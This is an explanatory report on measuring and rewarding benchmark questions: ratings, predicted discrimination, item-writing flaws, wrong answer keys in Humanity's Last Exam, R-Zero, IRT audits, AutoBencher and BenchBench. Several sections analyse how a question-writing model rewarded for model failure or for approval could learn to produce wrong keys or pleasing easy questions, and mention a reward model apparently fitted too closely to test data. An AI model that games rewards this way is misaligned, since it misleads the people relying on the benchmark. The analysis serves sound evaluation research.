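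Another measure of popularity is how many people choose to answer a question. Walsh (2017) studied two year groups of medical students at Cardiff University, who wrote 4,671 questions and submitted over 600,000 answers. It analysed the 100 most-answered questions in each of three course-years. The average correlation between a question and the total score was between 0.45 and 0.49 in each course-year, and only 2 of the 300 questions fell below 0.20, Cardiff's threshold for reusing a question in a real exam.

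These impressive numbers don't show that popular questions discriminate better, because the study did not analyse the less popular ones. A question posted early also has more time to collect answers, whatever its quality. The correlations may also be too high. If the analysis counted skipped questions as wrong, students who practised more would score higher on nearly every question, which would raise all the correlations. The low average success rates, 36% to 44%, make it plausible that the analysis did this.

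Huang and colleagues used student ratings as one of several filters. Their biochemistry students at the University of Sydney collected 667 questions from textbooks and websites, posted them on PeerWise and reviewed them. To be kept, a question needed at least ten answers, a single most popular option and a student rating of at least 2 on a scale from 0 (plain recall) to 6 (creative thinking). A teaching assistant then checked the remaining questions. The thirty that reached the exam did no better than questions from other sources. The researchers classed 24 of them as easy, and several had low or negative discrimination. This is weak evidence against ratings, because the rejected questions never reached the exam and might have done worse.

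Trying the questions on students was more informative. The researchers put 702 questions into low-stakes practice tests, where more than 90% of them received at least 25 answers. They looked for questions that had a discrimination index above 0.2 and that about 60% of students answered correctly, which left roughly 200 candidates. Discrimination in the practice tests broadly matched discrimination in the exam, though less closely for very high and very low values. Only four of the 126 exam questions they analysed were poor.

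None of those four came from the 30 student-written questions that academics had chosen and edited heavily. This may not be due to the academics' judgement, because these questions had also gone through the trial, and the researchers left out the ones that did badly. The researchers also noticed that, when choosing by hand, they tended to pick questions that showed creativity, insight and effort. Such questions may well discriminate, but the researchers warn that academic judgement does not always predict how a question will perform.

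No teaching staff can read millions of questions, so some researchers have automated the rating. In *DeepQR*, Ni, Bao and colleagues built a neural network that rates the quality of student-written questions. If a model like this learns from student ratings, it will also learn any preferences in them that are unrelated to discrimination.

### Asking models to predict discrimination

A more direct approach than asking for approval is to ask a model how well a question will discriminate. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, with 42 models and 793 reading-comprehension questions from Cambridge English exams. Students had already answered all the questions in pretests, so each question's true discrimination was known. Each model saw the passage, the question, the options and the correct answer, and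 had to estimate the question's discrimination as a number.

The exams span four levels, from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (the highest), and average discrimination falls from 0.41 at B1 to 0.24 at C2. Someone could therefore predict a question's discrimination fairly well from its level alone, without reading it. For this reason, the researchers also checked how well each method ranked questions within the same level, using a rank correlation, which compares two orderings and ignores the exact values.

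| Method | Rank correlation within a level |
|---|---|
| Direct prediction, median of 168 combinations of model and prompt | 0.012 |
| Direct prediction, best of the 168 (GPT-5.5) | 0.172 |
| Text models trained on known discrimination values | −0.076 to 0.014 |
| Item-rest correlation computed from models' answers | 0.231 |
| Difficulty measured on real students | 0.246 |

Direct prediction of discrimination mostly failed. The best of the 168 results probably overstates how well it works, because the researchers selected that result after seeing them all. The models' predictions also disagreed with each other, so averaging them is unlikely to help much. Many models seem to have predicted high discrimination for long passages and hard questions, but harder questions in this dataset discriminated less (correlation −0.37). Showing GPT-5.5 four examples with their true discrimination values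 raised the correlation between its predictions and the true values from 0.13 to 0.26 across all levels, but lowered it from 0.10 to 0.04 within levels. It had apparently learned what values are typical for each level.

The method that reached 0.231 uses the models' answers to the questions rather than their opinions of them. The researchers treated each combination of model and prompt as a test-taker and computed the item-rest correlation for each question. If we used this measure to guess which of two questions from the same level discriminates better among students, we would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The measure is no use for estimating the actual discrimination values, because its typical error was about twice that of assigning every question the overall average.

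It can still help find weak questions. If an exam board sent the lowest-scoring 20% of questions to human reviewers, it would catch about 41% of those with a true discrimination of 0.2 or less. About one in four of the questions it sent would be that weak, twice the rate in the whole set. Cambridge had already published these questions, so some of the models may have seen them during training, and the method might do better or worse on new ones.

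Almost all of the signal came from differences between models. The researchers told each model to answer as a student of low, medium or high proficiency, but the "high" students scored on average only 0.56 percentage points above the "low" ones. The correlation with student discrimination averaged −0.006 when all the test-takers were four versions of a single model, compared with 0.210 for 42 different models with no role-play. At least with prompts this simple, one model playing several students can't replace a group of different models.

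In an AI benchmark, the models are the test-takers, so an item-rest correlation from their answers measures discrimination directly. The low figure of 0.231 here suggests that the questions that separate models are mostly not the ones that separate students. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a model can predict which questions will separate other models. That might be easier than predicting which will separate students, but a reward based on such predictions would need its own evidence.

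### Checking for item-writing flaws

Readers may judge a test question better when asked specific questions about it than when asked for an overall verdict. Test writers have long kept lists of flaws to avoid, such as making the correct option the longest one. In *The Impact of Item-Writing Flaws on Difficulty and Discrimination*, Schmucker and Moore (2025) checked 7,126 multiple-choice questions for 19 such flaws, using an automated tool that combined text rules, language-processing methods and GPT-4o. The questions came from CK-12, an American provider of free school courses. Human experts had written them, and 448,000 students had supplied answers.

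Questions with more flaws had a lower discrimination parameter (a), but the correlation was only −0.17. It was −0.28 in physical science, −0.20 in life and earth science, and −0.03 in mathematics. Mistakes by the tool that identified the flaws may have weakened the correlation. In an earlier validation, it agreed with experts on 94% of individual judgements, but on all 19 judgements for only 38% of questions.

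Some flaws matter much more than others. With the other flaws held constant, a was about 0.32 lower for questions with more than one correct answer and about 0.22 lower for questions whose longest option was correct. Questions with answer options in an illogical order had higher discrimination, but this may only be because that flaw is most common in mathematics, where fewer questions discriminated poorly.

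A plain count treats these flaws as equal, so Schmucker and Moore also trained models to weight them using the student data. On new questions, the best predictions correlated with discrimination at 0.44 in physical science, 0.36 in life and earth science and 0.27 in mathematics. Given two science questions, only one of which had a discrimination (*a*) below 0.5, the best models ranked that one as riskier 75% to 80% of the time. They were less useful for compiling a list of weak questions, because only about one question in nine was that weak. At the settings tested, no model both found more than 44% of the weak questions and was right about more than 44% of those it flagged.

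This result is better than the one Chen and colleagues got by asking for a number, possibly for several reasons. A checklist covers only what is on the page, and student answers then determine how much each flaw counts. The checklist method also had nine times as many questions to learn from. Cambridge's professional editors had probably already removed most of the obvious flaws from their questions, which would leave a checklist little to find. Questions written by current AI models may be similarly clean, or may have flaws that the list doesn't cover.

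### Where approval can be used

The best-supported use of readers, whether people or models, is to reject questions. Readers agree fairly well on whether the answer key is right and whether only one option is correct, and a question that fails either check is bad whatever its statistics. They judge the question itself more reliably than they predict how test-takers will behave.

Opinions are also useful for deciding which questions to review or try out first. If the questions a checklist flags are weak twice as often as questions overall, the checklist saves work. Its false alarms do little harm if a human or a trial makes the final decision, but without that check some good questions would be permanently lost.

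Rewarding a writer in proportion to the ratings its questions receive is much harder to defend. Even a real correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 between approval and discrimination might not survive training, because the writer would learn whatever raises ratings most easily. In the studies from Bonn and Warsaw, students rated easier questions higher. A writer that learned to please them might drift towards questions that everyone can solve, which have no discrimination.

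Ratings are also a poor way to compare two writers unless the raters don't know who wrote each question and the questions are about equally hard. Even then, questions with equal ratings may not discriminate equally well, as the Singapore family medicine study showed.

People have many reasons to like or reuse a question, so votes on prompts and reuse of benchmarks are also hard to interpret. Researchers may keep an old benchmark to compare new results with earlier ones, which may be why RealToxicityPrompts stayed in use for so long. Reuse can also result from discrimination, because adaptive tests tend to pick the same highly discriminating items repeatedly. We can't tell from a count of uses which of these happened.

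Testing directly whether approval predicts discrimination would not be expensive. Researchers could ask people to rate about 200 questions without knowing who wrote them, run the questions on a large and varied panel of models, and correlate the ratings with discrimination, controlling for difficulty. That is roughly enough questions to detect a correlation of 0.2 four times out of five, though noise in the measured discrimination would increase the number needed. Researchers with access to PeerWise data could run the student version without collecting new answers.

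## Rewards for questions that models fail

Counting how many models fail a question is easier than finding out whether it separates them, because it takes only a few models and an answer key. Benchmark organisers can pay people for questions that models get wrong, and developers can train a model to write such questions. But a model also appears to fail when the answer key is wrong, and a wrong key is much easier to produce than a hard question.

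### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 academic questions written by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how HLE's organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected the questions. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

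The organisers chose the winners, so the prizes did not depend on difficulty alone, but a question was eligible only if a set of models had first failed it. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. All of them had to fail a short-answer question, but one could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since it might have guessed.

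Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check. Reviewers with graduate degrees then reviewed each question one to three times to help contributors improve it. In a second round, organisers and reviewers approved the final set. Because many questions were specialised, the organisers expected reviewers to judge whether each question followed the guidelines, but not to verify its full solution.

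This kind of filter raises the share of wrong keys even when contributors are careful. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, and that all passed because no model gave the same wrong answer. They would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 16%. The problem gets worse as models improve. If 3% of keys are wrong and the models together solve 99% of the other questions, three quarters of the questions that pass will have a wrong key.

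### Wrong keys in HLE

FutureHouse used its own AI agent for searching scientific literature, along with independent experts, to check 321 chemistry and biology questions from HLE. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the errors to the rule that models had to fail each question. Reviewers had also spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

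Before the release, the organisers ran their own audit by having students from top American universities solve 200 questions in full. They then removed or revised questions with similar faults throughout the set and repeated the audit with 200 new questions. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the final answer keys. A later review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%, or 25% if one expert's disagreement was enough to count.

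Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's figure may therefore come from the review procedure. The organisers let several reviewers and the question's author argue until they agreed. This can keep a sound question from being rejected, for example when the author knows of a decades-old paper that the reviewers missed, but authors have a reason to defend their own questions.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole benchmark. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revisions also fixed faults such as ambiguous wording and missing assumptions, so not all 1,143 had wrong keys. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version than on the original. On questions where the wording or key had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up roughly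 a quarter of the benchmark. Some of the gain may be artificial, though, because the experts revising the questions could consult models' answers.

The organisers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. They also planned HLE-Rolling, which they would update regularly with corrections and new questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026). Refining a benchmark can remove wrong answer keys, but only after the prizes have gone out, and it doesn't make the next contributor check an answer more carefully. That would require a rule that pays contributors only after someone else has worked out the same answer.

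### R-Zero

When a language model writes the questions, researchers can apply a difficulty reward thousands of times without human review. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of the same model and trains them in turn. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers them. The aim was to improve the Solver's reasoning without human-written questions or answers, rather than to build a test.

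The Solver answers each question ten times. If p̂ is the share of its answers that match its most common answer, the Challenger's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

The reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 when eight agree, and 0 when all ten agree. R-Zero then subtracts a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch, and gives no reward for a question in the wrong format.

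This reward is closely related to spread, p(1 − p), which also peaks at one half. The paper justifies the reward with a formula in which the Solver's potential to learn is at least proportional to p̂(1 − p̂). But R-Zero calculates the reward from ten answers by one model, rather than from the answers of a panel of different models, so the reward doesn't show whether a stronger model would do better on the question than a weaker one.

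p̂ is also not really a success rate, although the paper calls it the Solver's "empirical accuracy". Nobody knows the correct answer, so R-Zero uses the Solver's most common answer as the key. The Challenger's instructions ask it to supply an answer too, but R-Zero doesn't use that one as the key. If the Solver gives one wrong answer five times and the right answer four times, R-Zero treats the wrong answer as correct and gives the Challenger the full reward.

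R-Zero generates 8,000 questions to train the Solver and keeps those on which between three and seven of the Solver's ten answers agree. It then rewards the Solver for giving the most common answer. The lower limit removes many ambiguous questions, because the Solver's answers to these tend to scatter. But a question with two reasonable readings still passes if the Solver's answers split evenly between them.

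The researchers checked the answer keys against GPT-4o's answers in one analysis and Gemini's in another, treating those answers as correct. The table shows the results for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training round | Correct keys, judged by GPT-4o | Correct keys, judged by Gemini | Solver's average on mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
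| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not reported | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The two judges gave different accuracy figures for the answer keys, but both showed accuracy falling. According to Gemini, more than half the keys were wrong by the third round. The questions also got harder. A fixed version of the Solver agreed with GPT-4o on 59% of the first round's questions but only 47% of the third round's. As the Challenger moved towards questions that were hard for the Solver, the Solver's majority vote was correct less often.

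The Solver still improved for three rounds from a starting score of 42.6. Most of the gain came in the first round, when the keys were most accurate. Its score fell after the fourth round. Wrong keys alone do not seem to explain the drop, because a smaller model began to decline while about 71% of its keys were still right. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that training on a model's own output also reduces variety and amplifies its biases.

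Results were worse when a single model both wrote and solved the questions. The share of its answer keys that were correct fell from 63% in the first round to 33% in the third, and its mathematics score declined from the second round on. The researchers suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

One remedy is to get the answer key from something other than a vote. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes programming tasks and a computer checks them by running the code. Its keys should be far more reliable, but in the comparison by Huang, Yu and colleagues, the method raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average to only 46.4. R-Zero scored higher, which may be because it trained directly on mathematics. Training can apparently work despite many wrong keys, perhaps because their effects partly average out. Wrong keys do more harm in a test, because they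 penalise the models that answer correctly.

*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects to the reward itself because it "captures only how confused the solver is". *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) replaces it with a reward for disagreement among several solvers, and Ask-E uses two solvers. Comparing solvers does take differences between models into account, but disagreement alone does not show which solver is right.

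### Keeping the hardest items

Benchmark builders can also write the questions first and then keep the hardest. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) tests models on multiple-choice questions for actuaries, who calculate insurance and pension risks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions and the wrong options, and OpenAI's o3 checked them. Schmidt generated 200 questions and kept the 100 that a panel of 50 models most often missed, arguing that this "preserves discriminative power at the top".

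The selection did remove questions that could hardly separate the models. About 94% of the models solved the easiest question Schmidt kept, so the 100 discarded questions were at least that easy. The hardest question still had a success rate of 7.8%.

The top four models, however, tied with 98 correct answers out of 100. Each missed two questions, so all four solved at least 92 of the same supposedly hard questions. We can't use those questions to tell which of the four is best.

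This happened because Schmidt averaged over the whole panel, which included several small or older models. A question gets a low average if weak and middling models fail it, even if every leading model solves it. To separate the leading models, Schmidt would have needed questions that some of them solve and others miss. With so few leading models, many questions would meet that condition by chance, so Schmidt would have needed to rerun the chosen questions and collect fresh answers.

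Changing the format may have helped more than selecting for difficulty. On a separate set of 100 calculation questions, the models wrote out their answers instead of choosing an option, and another model graded the answers. The best score was 87%, which leaves more room for the top models to differ. But the questions were also different, so it is unclear how much the format contributed.

Selecting hard questions also tends to raise the share of faulty ones. The checking model, o3, still flagged about 15% of the generated questions after one attempt at repair, and Schmidt kept them in the pool. Most of their answer keys are probably right, since four models matched the key on 98 of the final 100 questions. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because o3 was one of the four and strong models can make the same mistake.

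### Questions that no model solves

Schmidt's argument fails completely for questions that no model solves. The following example uses the eight ranked models from earlier, with model 1 the strongest, and three new questions.

| Item | Models that solve it | Share that fails | Correlation with ability rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | none | 1.00 | undefined |
| E | 1 | 0.875 | +0.58 |
| F | 8 | 0.875 | −0.58 |

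A reward equal to the share of models that fail is highest for D, which doesn't separate any models. E and F get the same reward, although only the weakest model solves F. Item E is valuable even though its correlation is lower than item A's 0.87, because it separates the two strongest models, which A does not.

Item D may become useful when better models are released, because an item gives the most information about models whose ability matches its difficulty. A benchmark builder can therefore reasonably save some unsolved questions for later.

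Many HLE questions that separated no models at first could separate stronger ones later. When HLE came out, it barely separated the models that had been used to filter its questions. They scored between 2.7% and 8.0%, and the organisers attributed even these scores to chance variation in the models' answers. GPT-5 later scored 25.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026).

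Questions with wrong answer keys stay unsolved, however, so they make up a growing share of the questions that models still fail. Suppose that 15.4% of HLE's keys are wrong, in line with the organisers' estimate of expert disagreement, and that Claude Fable 5.2 never matches a wrong key. About 60% of the questions it still misses would then have wrong keys (15.4 of the remaining 25.8 percentage points). A writer who studied those questions to learn what strong models find hard would mostly be studying questions with wrong keys.

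In a more extreme example, Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, inspected 27 questions from established benchmarks that every general-purpose language model in their panel had missed. By their account, 22 had the wrong key and the other five had no single best answer. Most of the 27 came from RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses. For a request for an escargot recipe, the key rated a one-sentence summary above a full recipe with measurements and an oven temperature. These benchmarks are much easier than HLE, where more of the unsolved questions are likely to be sound but hard.

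### The four-parameter model

We can tell a hard question from one with a wrong answer key by looking at which models fail it. Stronger models usually do better on a hard question, even if only the best can solve it. If the key is wrong, stronger models are more likely to find the true answer, and so less likely to match the key.

The four-parameter model can describe both patterns. It gives the chance of matching the key as

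P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where θ, a, b and σ mean the same as in the two-parameter model. For a very weak model, the chance approaches c, which allows for guessing. For a very strong model, it approaches the upper limit, d. In human testing, a d slightly below 1 allows for careless slips by strong test-takers.

If d is 1, the curve rises with ability until success is almost certain, but if d is 0, it falls from c towards zero, even though a is still positive. The four-parameter model can therefore represent item C from the earlier example, which only the four weaker models solved, while the two-parameter model with a positive a cannot.

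Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and compare the average log-likelihoods. The average is 0 if the curve predicts every result with certainty and negative otherwise. For item C, a curve with d = 0 can drop from 1 to 0 between models 5 and 4, which predicts all eight results and gives an average of 0. With d = 1, the best curve is a flat line at one half, which gives an average of ln(0.5) = −0.69. Subtracting the d = 1 average from the d = 0 average gives +0.69, which strongly suggests that the answer key is wrong. For item A, which the four stronger models solved, the difference is −0.69.

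No model solves item D, so both versions fit it perfectly with a curve that stays at zero, and the difference is zero. The method therefore gives no information about the questions that a pure difficulty reward scores highest, which is why the 27 unsolved questions needed inspection by hand.

### The audit of 20,986 items

Land and Bikel applied this method to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test whether a model can identify the best response to a prompt, and the other three are multiple-choice tests of mathematics and science. The panel had 114 models from 2023 to 2026, chosen so that no two had nearly the same pattern of right and wrong answers.

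They first removed items with tied or invalid answers and items on which all the general-purpose models agreed, which left 19,164. They then estimated each model's ability from the 16,300 items whose correlation with the rest of their group was above 0.2. This keeps most items with wrong answer keys from distorting the ability scale. Finally, they held the abilities fixed and fitted the two curves to each item.

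The table compares their method with simpler ones. Each method ranks the items from most to least suspicious, and the figures are how many of the top 200 had wrong answer keys, excluding items with no clear best answer.

| How the items are ranked | Wrong keys in the top 200 |
|---|---|
| Fit with d = 0 compared with d = 1 | 95.0% |
| Failures among the ten strongest models | 91.5% |
| Low correlation with the other items | 88.0% |
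| Failures among all models | 73.5% |

The last row shows that nearly three quarters of the questions the panel missed most often had the wrong answer key, so a reward for failure would have gone mainly to faulty questions. The share should be lower on benchmarks with more truly hard questions, but the reward would still encourage models to write questions with wrong keys.

The table also shows that most of the benefit comes from checking whether strong models fail, which takes no curve fitting. The two-curve method does somewhat better and doesn't require choosing how many models count as strong. It flagged 874 items in all, of which 81% had a wrong answer key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag.

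Many errors came from rules that labelled answers automatically. One JavaScript question asked for two counts, but the answer marked as correct returned only the second because of a quirk of the language. The automatic tests missed this. Other benchmarks copied their errors from older ones. In a question from GSM8K, two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The answer key gives 150 apples, and the right answer, 240, is not among the options.

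Some flagged questions were ambiguous. In one, a carriage ride costs $15 for the first paid hour, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". Three paid hours cost $75 if the second and third hours cost $30 each, or $105 if the price doubles every hour. If R-Zero's Solver had split its answers evenly between $75 and $105, the Challenger would have earned the maximum reward, before any penalty for repetition.

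Wrong keys can even favour a model that has learned the test. On the benchmarks that compare responses, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score responses, agreed with 78% of the keys that the method flagged, while similar models agreed with 38%. The Skywork model may have seen the benchmark data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these tests. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data is not public.

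### When strong models share an error

The 95% figure measures agreement with another model's verdicts, not with human experts. GPT-5.4 decided whether each key was wrong after reading arguments from strong models on both sides. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, but removing it left the ranking almost unchanged, so its own answers did not determine the result. This does not rule out a bias it shares with other strong models. If they all make the same mistake, the method will flag a correct key and GPT-5.4 may confirm the error.

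Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items by hand, except those in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They found that GPT-5.4 had caught many real errors but sometimes accepted an answer key when the question had no clear best answer.

GPQA Diamond shows what a shared error might look like. Experts validated its questions, so Land and Bikel treated all its answer keys as correct, but their method still flagged 6 of the 165 questions. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones settled on the same plausible wrong option. A wrong key could produce the same pattern of answers, so only a specialist could tell whether any of the six keys are wrong.

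Land and Bikel therefore recommend using the method to choose questions for human review, not to correct answer keys automatically. The same caution applies to rewards. If a question writer lost its reward whenever strong models did worse than weak ones, it would learn to avoid wrong keys, but also to avoid some of the most useful questions, those that expose a misconception common to the strongest models.

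The method also needs a large panel. With all 114 models, 98% of the top 100 items had wrong keys. That share fell to 90% with 29 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7. Hard new benchmarks, where checking keys matters most, often have too few results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* dataset covers 1,792 HLE questions and 19 models, but only 39% of the question-model pairs have a result, or about seven per question. Most of the older models would have failed nearly every question.

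## AutoBencher and BenchBench: measuring models as test designers

A panel of models that is too small to judge single questions can still be used to compare question writers, because much of the noise averages out over hundreds of questions.

### How AutoBencher searches for topics

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) is an early system for writing benchmarks automatically. It defines a good benchmark by a formula and uses GPT-4 Turbo to search for topics that score well on that formula.

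In each of eight rounds, GPT-4 Turbo proposed five topics. The system dropped any that were not important enough, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 questions on each of the rest. It wrote them using material that the tested models did not get, such as Wikipedia articles for history, economics and science, and Python libraries for mathematics. A weaker model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered the questions, and its accuracy went into the next prompt so that GPT-4 Turbo could propose harder topics. Finally, the system scored every topic on a panel of 17 models, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 300 to 500 questions on the best one.

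The extra material was essential. Without Wikipedia articles, GPT-4 Turbo wrote economics questions that the two best models answered perfectly.

The formula has four parts:

| Aim | How AutoBencher calculates it |
|---|---|
| Salience | 1 if the topic counts as important, otherwise 0 |
| Difficulty | 1 − the highest accuracy of any model |
| Separation | the average distance between each model's accuracy and the panel's mean accuracy |
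| Novelty | 1 − the rank correlation between the models' accuracies and those predicted from earlier benchmarks |

Among topics with a salience of 1, the system picks the one with the highest value of

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation

The factor of 10 is there because separation values are small.

For most subjects, a topic counted as salient if its Wikipedia article had at least 500,000 page views. For mathematics and safety, the researchers judged salience by hand. Popularity therefore limits which topics are allowed but is not part of the reward, so a question about Fordism (0.5 million views) is at no disadvantage to one about the late Permian extinction (1.6 million).

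A popular topic also doesn't guarantee an important question. Crowdworkers rated AutoBencher's economics questions slightly more important on average than those in MMLU, a widely used benchmark of academic subjects. But they judged 10% of AutoBencher's questions to have no importance, compared with 2% of MMLU's.

Novelty is high when earlier benchmarks do not predict which models will do well. On questions about Fordism, Gemini Pro fell from sixth place on existing economics tests to near the bottom of the 17 models, while the small open model OpenChat-3.5 rose from eighth to the top two. This may reflect a real gap in Gemini Pro's knowledge, but random noise also counts as novel because it is hard to predict. Wrong answer keys can raise both novelty and difficulty, and human checkers found errors in about 5% of AutoBencher's questions.

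To test whether the results came from the topics or from GPT-4 Turbo's way of writing, Li and colleagues asked people to write questions on the same topics. Novelty averaged 0.30 for the human-written questions, 0.40 for AutoBencher's and 0.13 for MMLU's, so much of the effect came from the topics.

### AutoBencher's small gain in separation

Li and colleagues report that AutoBencher improved novelty by 27 percentage points, difficulty by 22 and separation by about 1. These figures match the averages for the three subjects in this table, which compares MMLU with AutoBencher.

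| Subject | Novelty | Difficulty | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05 → 0.39 | 0.103 → 0.440 | 0.031 → 0.042 |
| Economics | 0.13 → 0.43 | 0.056 → 0.321 | 0.011 → 0.026 |
| Science | 0.22 → 0.39 | 0.400 → 0.475 | 0.020 → 0.031 |

The paper says the improvements hold in all domains, but its results show lower separation in mathematics (0.122, against 0.178 for the human-written benchmark) and lower difficulty for multilingual questions (0.113 against 0.606).

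The gain in separation may be small because the search optimizes only for difficulty. Measuring separation requires answers from all the models, so the system uses it only to choose among topics it has already found.

Separation may not have improved. The average gain of 0.012 is smaller than the 0.016 by which separation typically varies by chance in a set of the final size. Applying the separation formula to the accuracies the paper lists for all 17 models gives 0.06 to 0.09 for AutoBencher and 0.13 to 0.15 for MMLU, which reverses the published result. The published values are much lower, so the researchers may have used fewer models or calculated separation differently.

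For safety tests, AutoBencher's formula rewards harmful requests that models fail to refuse, using the average failure rate across the panel. This can reveal weaknesses that the models share, but it gives no extra credit for separating safer models from less safe ones.

### Discrimination scores for whole benchmarks

Separation describes a whole benchmark rather than an item. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, use a similar measure to compare 15 existing benchmarks on 11 models. Their discriminability score is

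D = (s / m) × √q

where m is the models' mean score, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and q is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than two percentage points. D ranged from 0.11 for ARC, a set of science questions, to 0.79 for the advanced mathematics benchmark OmniMath.

Dividing by the mean favours hard benchmarks. Scores ran from 49% to 87% on MATH-500 and from 11% to 32% on the instruction-following benchmark IFBench. IFBench's range is about half as wide, but its D is 0.31, compared with 0.16 for MATH-500. A writer rewarded for D could increase its reward by writing questions that lower every model's score.

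Like AutoBencher's separation, D also ignores which models score higher. Qian and colleagues therefore add a second measure, based on how often a smaller model solves a question that a larger model from the same family fails. This happened in about 1% of comparisons on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 12% on SIQA, a test of social reasoning. The measure relies on larger models being better, which is a reasonable assumption for mathematics but might not be for truthfulness.

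They then used both measures to select about 35% of the questions. Model rankings from the selected questions had a rank correlation of 0.93 with those from the full benchmarks, but random selection achieved 0.91. Rankings from the selected questions were more stable (0.69, against 0.59 for the full benchmarks). Some of that stability comes from the selection method, which removes questions on which smaller models beat larger ones.

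### How BenchBench compares writers

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models write tests, using statistics for each item. It starts from four existing benchmarks, in computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think). Variations in language and use of images give nine versions in total. (An unrelated software package, introduced in *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, has the same name.)

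For each version, the researchers made a domain card, a structured summary of the original benchmark's topics, typical terms, language and use of images. Six models each used the cards to write about 300 questions per version. Quotas set the mix of topics, question formats and five difficulty levels, as well as the split between standard questions and "adversarial" ones, which target likely mistakes. If a batch fell short of a quota, the system requested more questions of the missing kind.

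Ten models then answered the questions. A program checked multiple-choice answers, numbers and formulas where it could, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the rest, about 22%. English computer science had two extra models writing questions and two extra models answering them.

The system removed questions that broke the format rules, and a judge model flagged questions that were ambiguous, badly posed or had the wrong answer key. Of 16,669 questions, 14,893 (89%) remained. The researchers call the share of questions removed the "broken rate".

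Questions meant to be harder were more often broken. The filter removed 4% of questions at the lowest difficulty level and 20% at the highest. It removed 19% of adversarial questions, compared with 8% of standard ones. The models that wrote the questions also assigned the difficulty levels, so the levels reflect intended difficulty, which may differ from actual difficulty.

### The six writers

Discrimination in this table is the mean item-rest correlation of the surviving questions that a program could score. The last column is a composite index, calculated for this report from the other figures and explained at the end of this section.

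| Writer | Broken | Mean discrimination | Negative discrimination | Mean success rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% | 0.826 | +4.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% | 0.840 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% | 0.812 | −0.2 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% | 0.857 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% | 0.836 | +0.1 |
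| Qwen3-Next | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% | 0.808 | −4.2 |

gpt-5-mini is clearly ahead, with the fewest broken questions and the highest discrimination. The four writers in the middle are close together. Success rates are also similar, so how hard the questions were does not explain gpt-5-mini's lead. The paper's counts of surviving questions per writer add up to only 5,137, however, so these averages may not cover all nine versions.

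Writers that produced more broken questions tended to have surviving questions that discriminated less well, with a correlation of −0.62. Zheng and colleagues suggest that ambiguity and unstable answer keys add noise, which is plausible because a writer that produces many obvious faults probably also produces some that the filter misses. But the correlation is based on six writers, so its 95% interval is roughly −0.95 to 0.39. It weakens to about −0.15 without gpt-5-mini, and is close to zero among the eight writers in English computer science.

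### Answering well and writing well

Zheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of only about 0.37 between how well models answer questions and how well they design tests, and concluded that design is a distinct ability. If they are right, we can't choose a question writer from an ordinary leaderboard. But the correlation is based on six models, so its confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.9, which is compatible with either no relationship or a very strong one.

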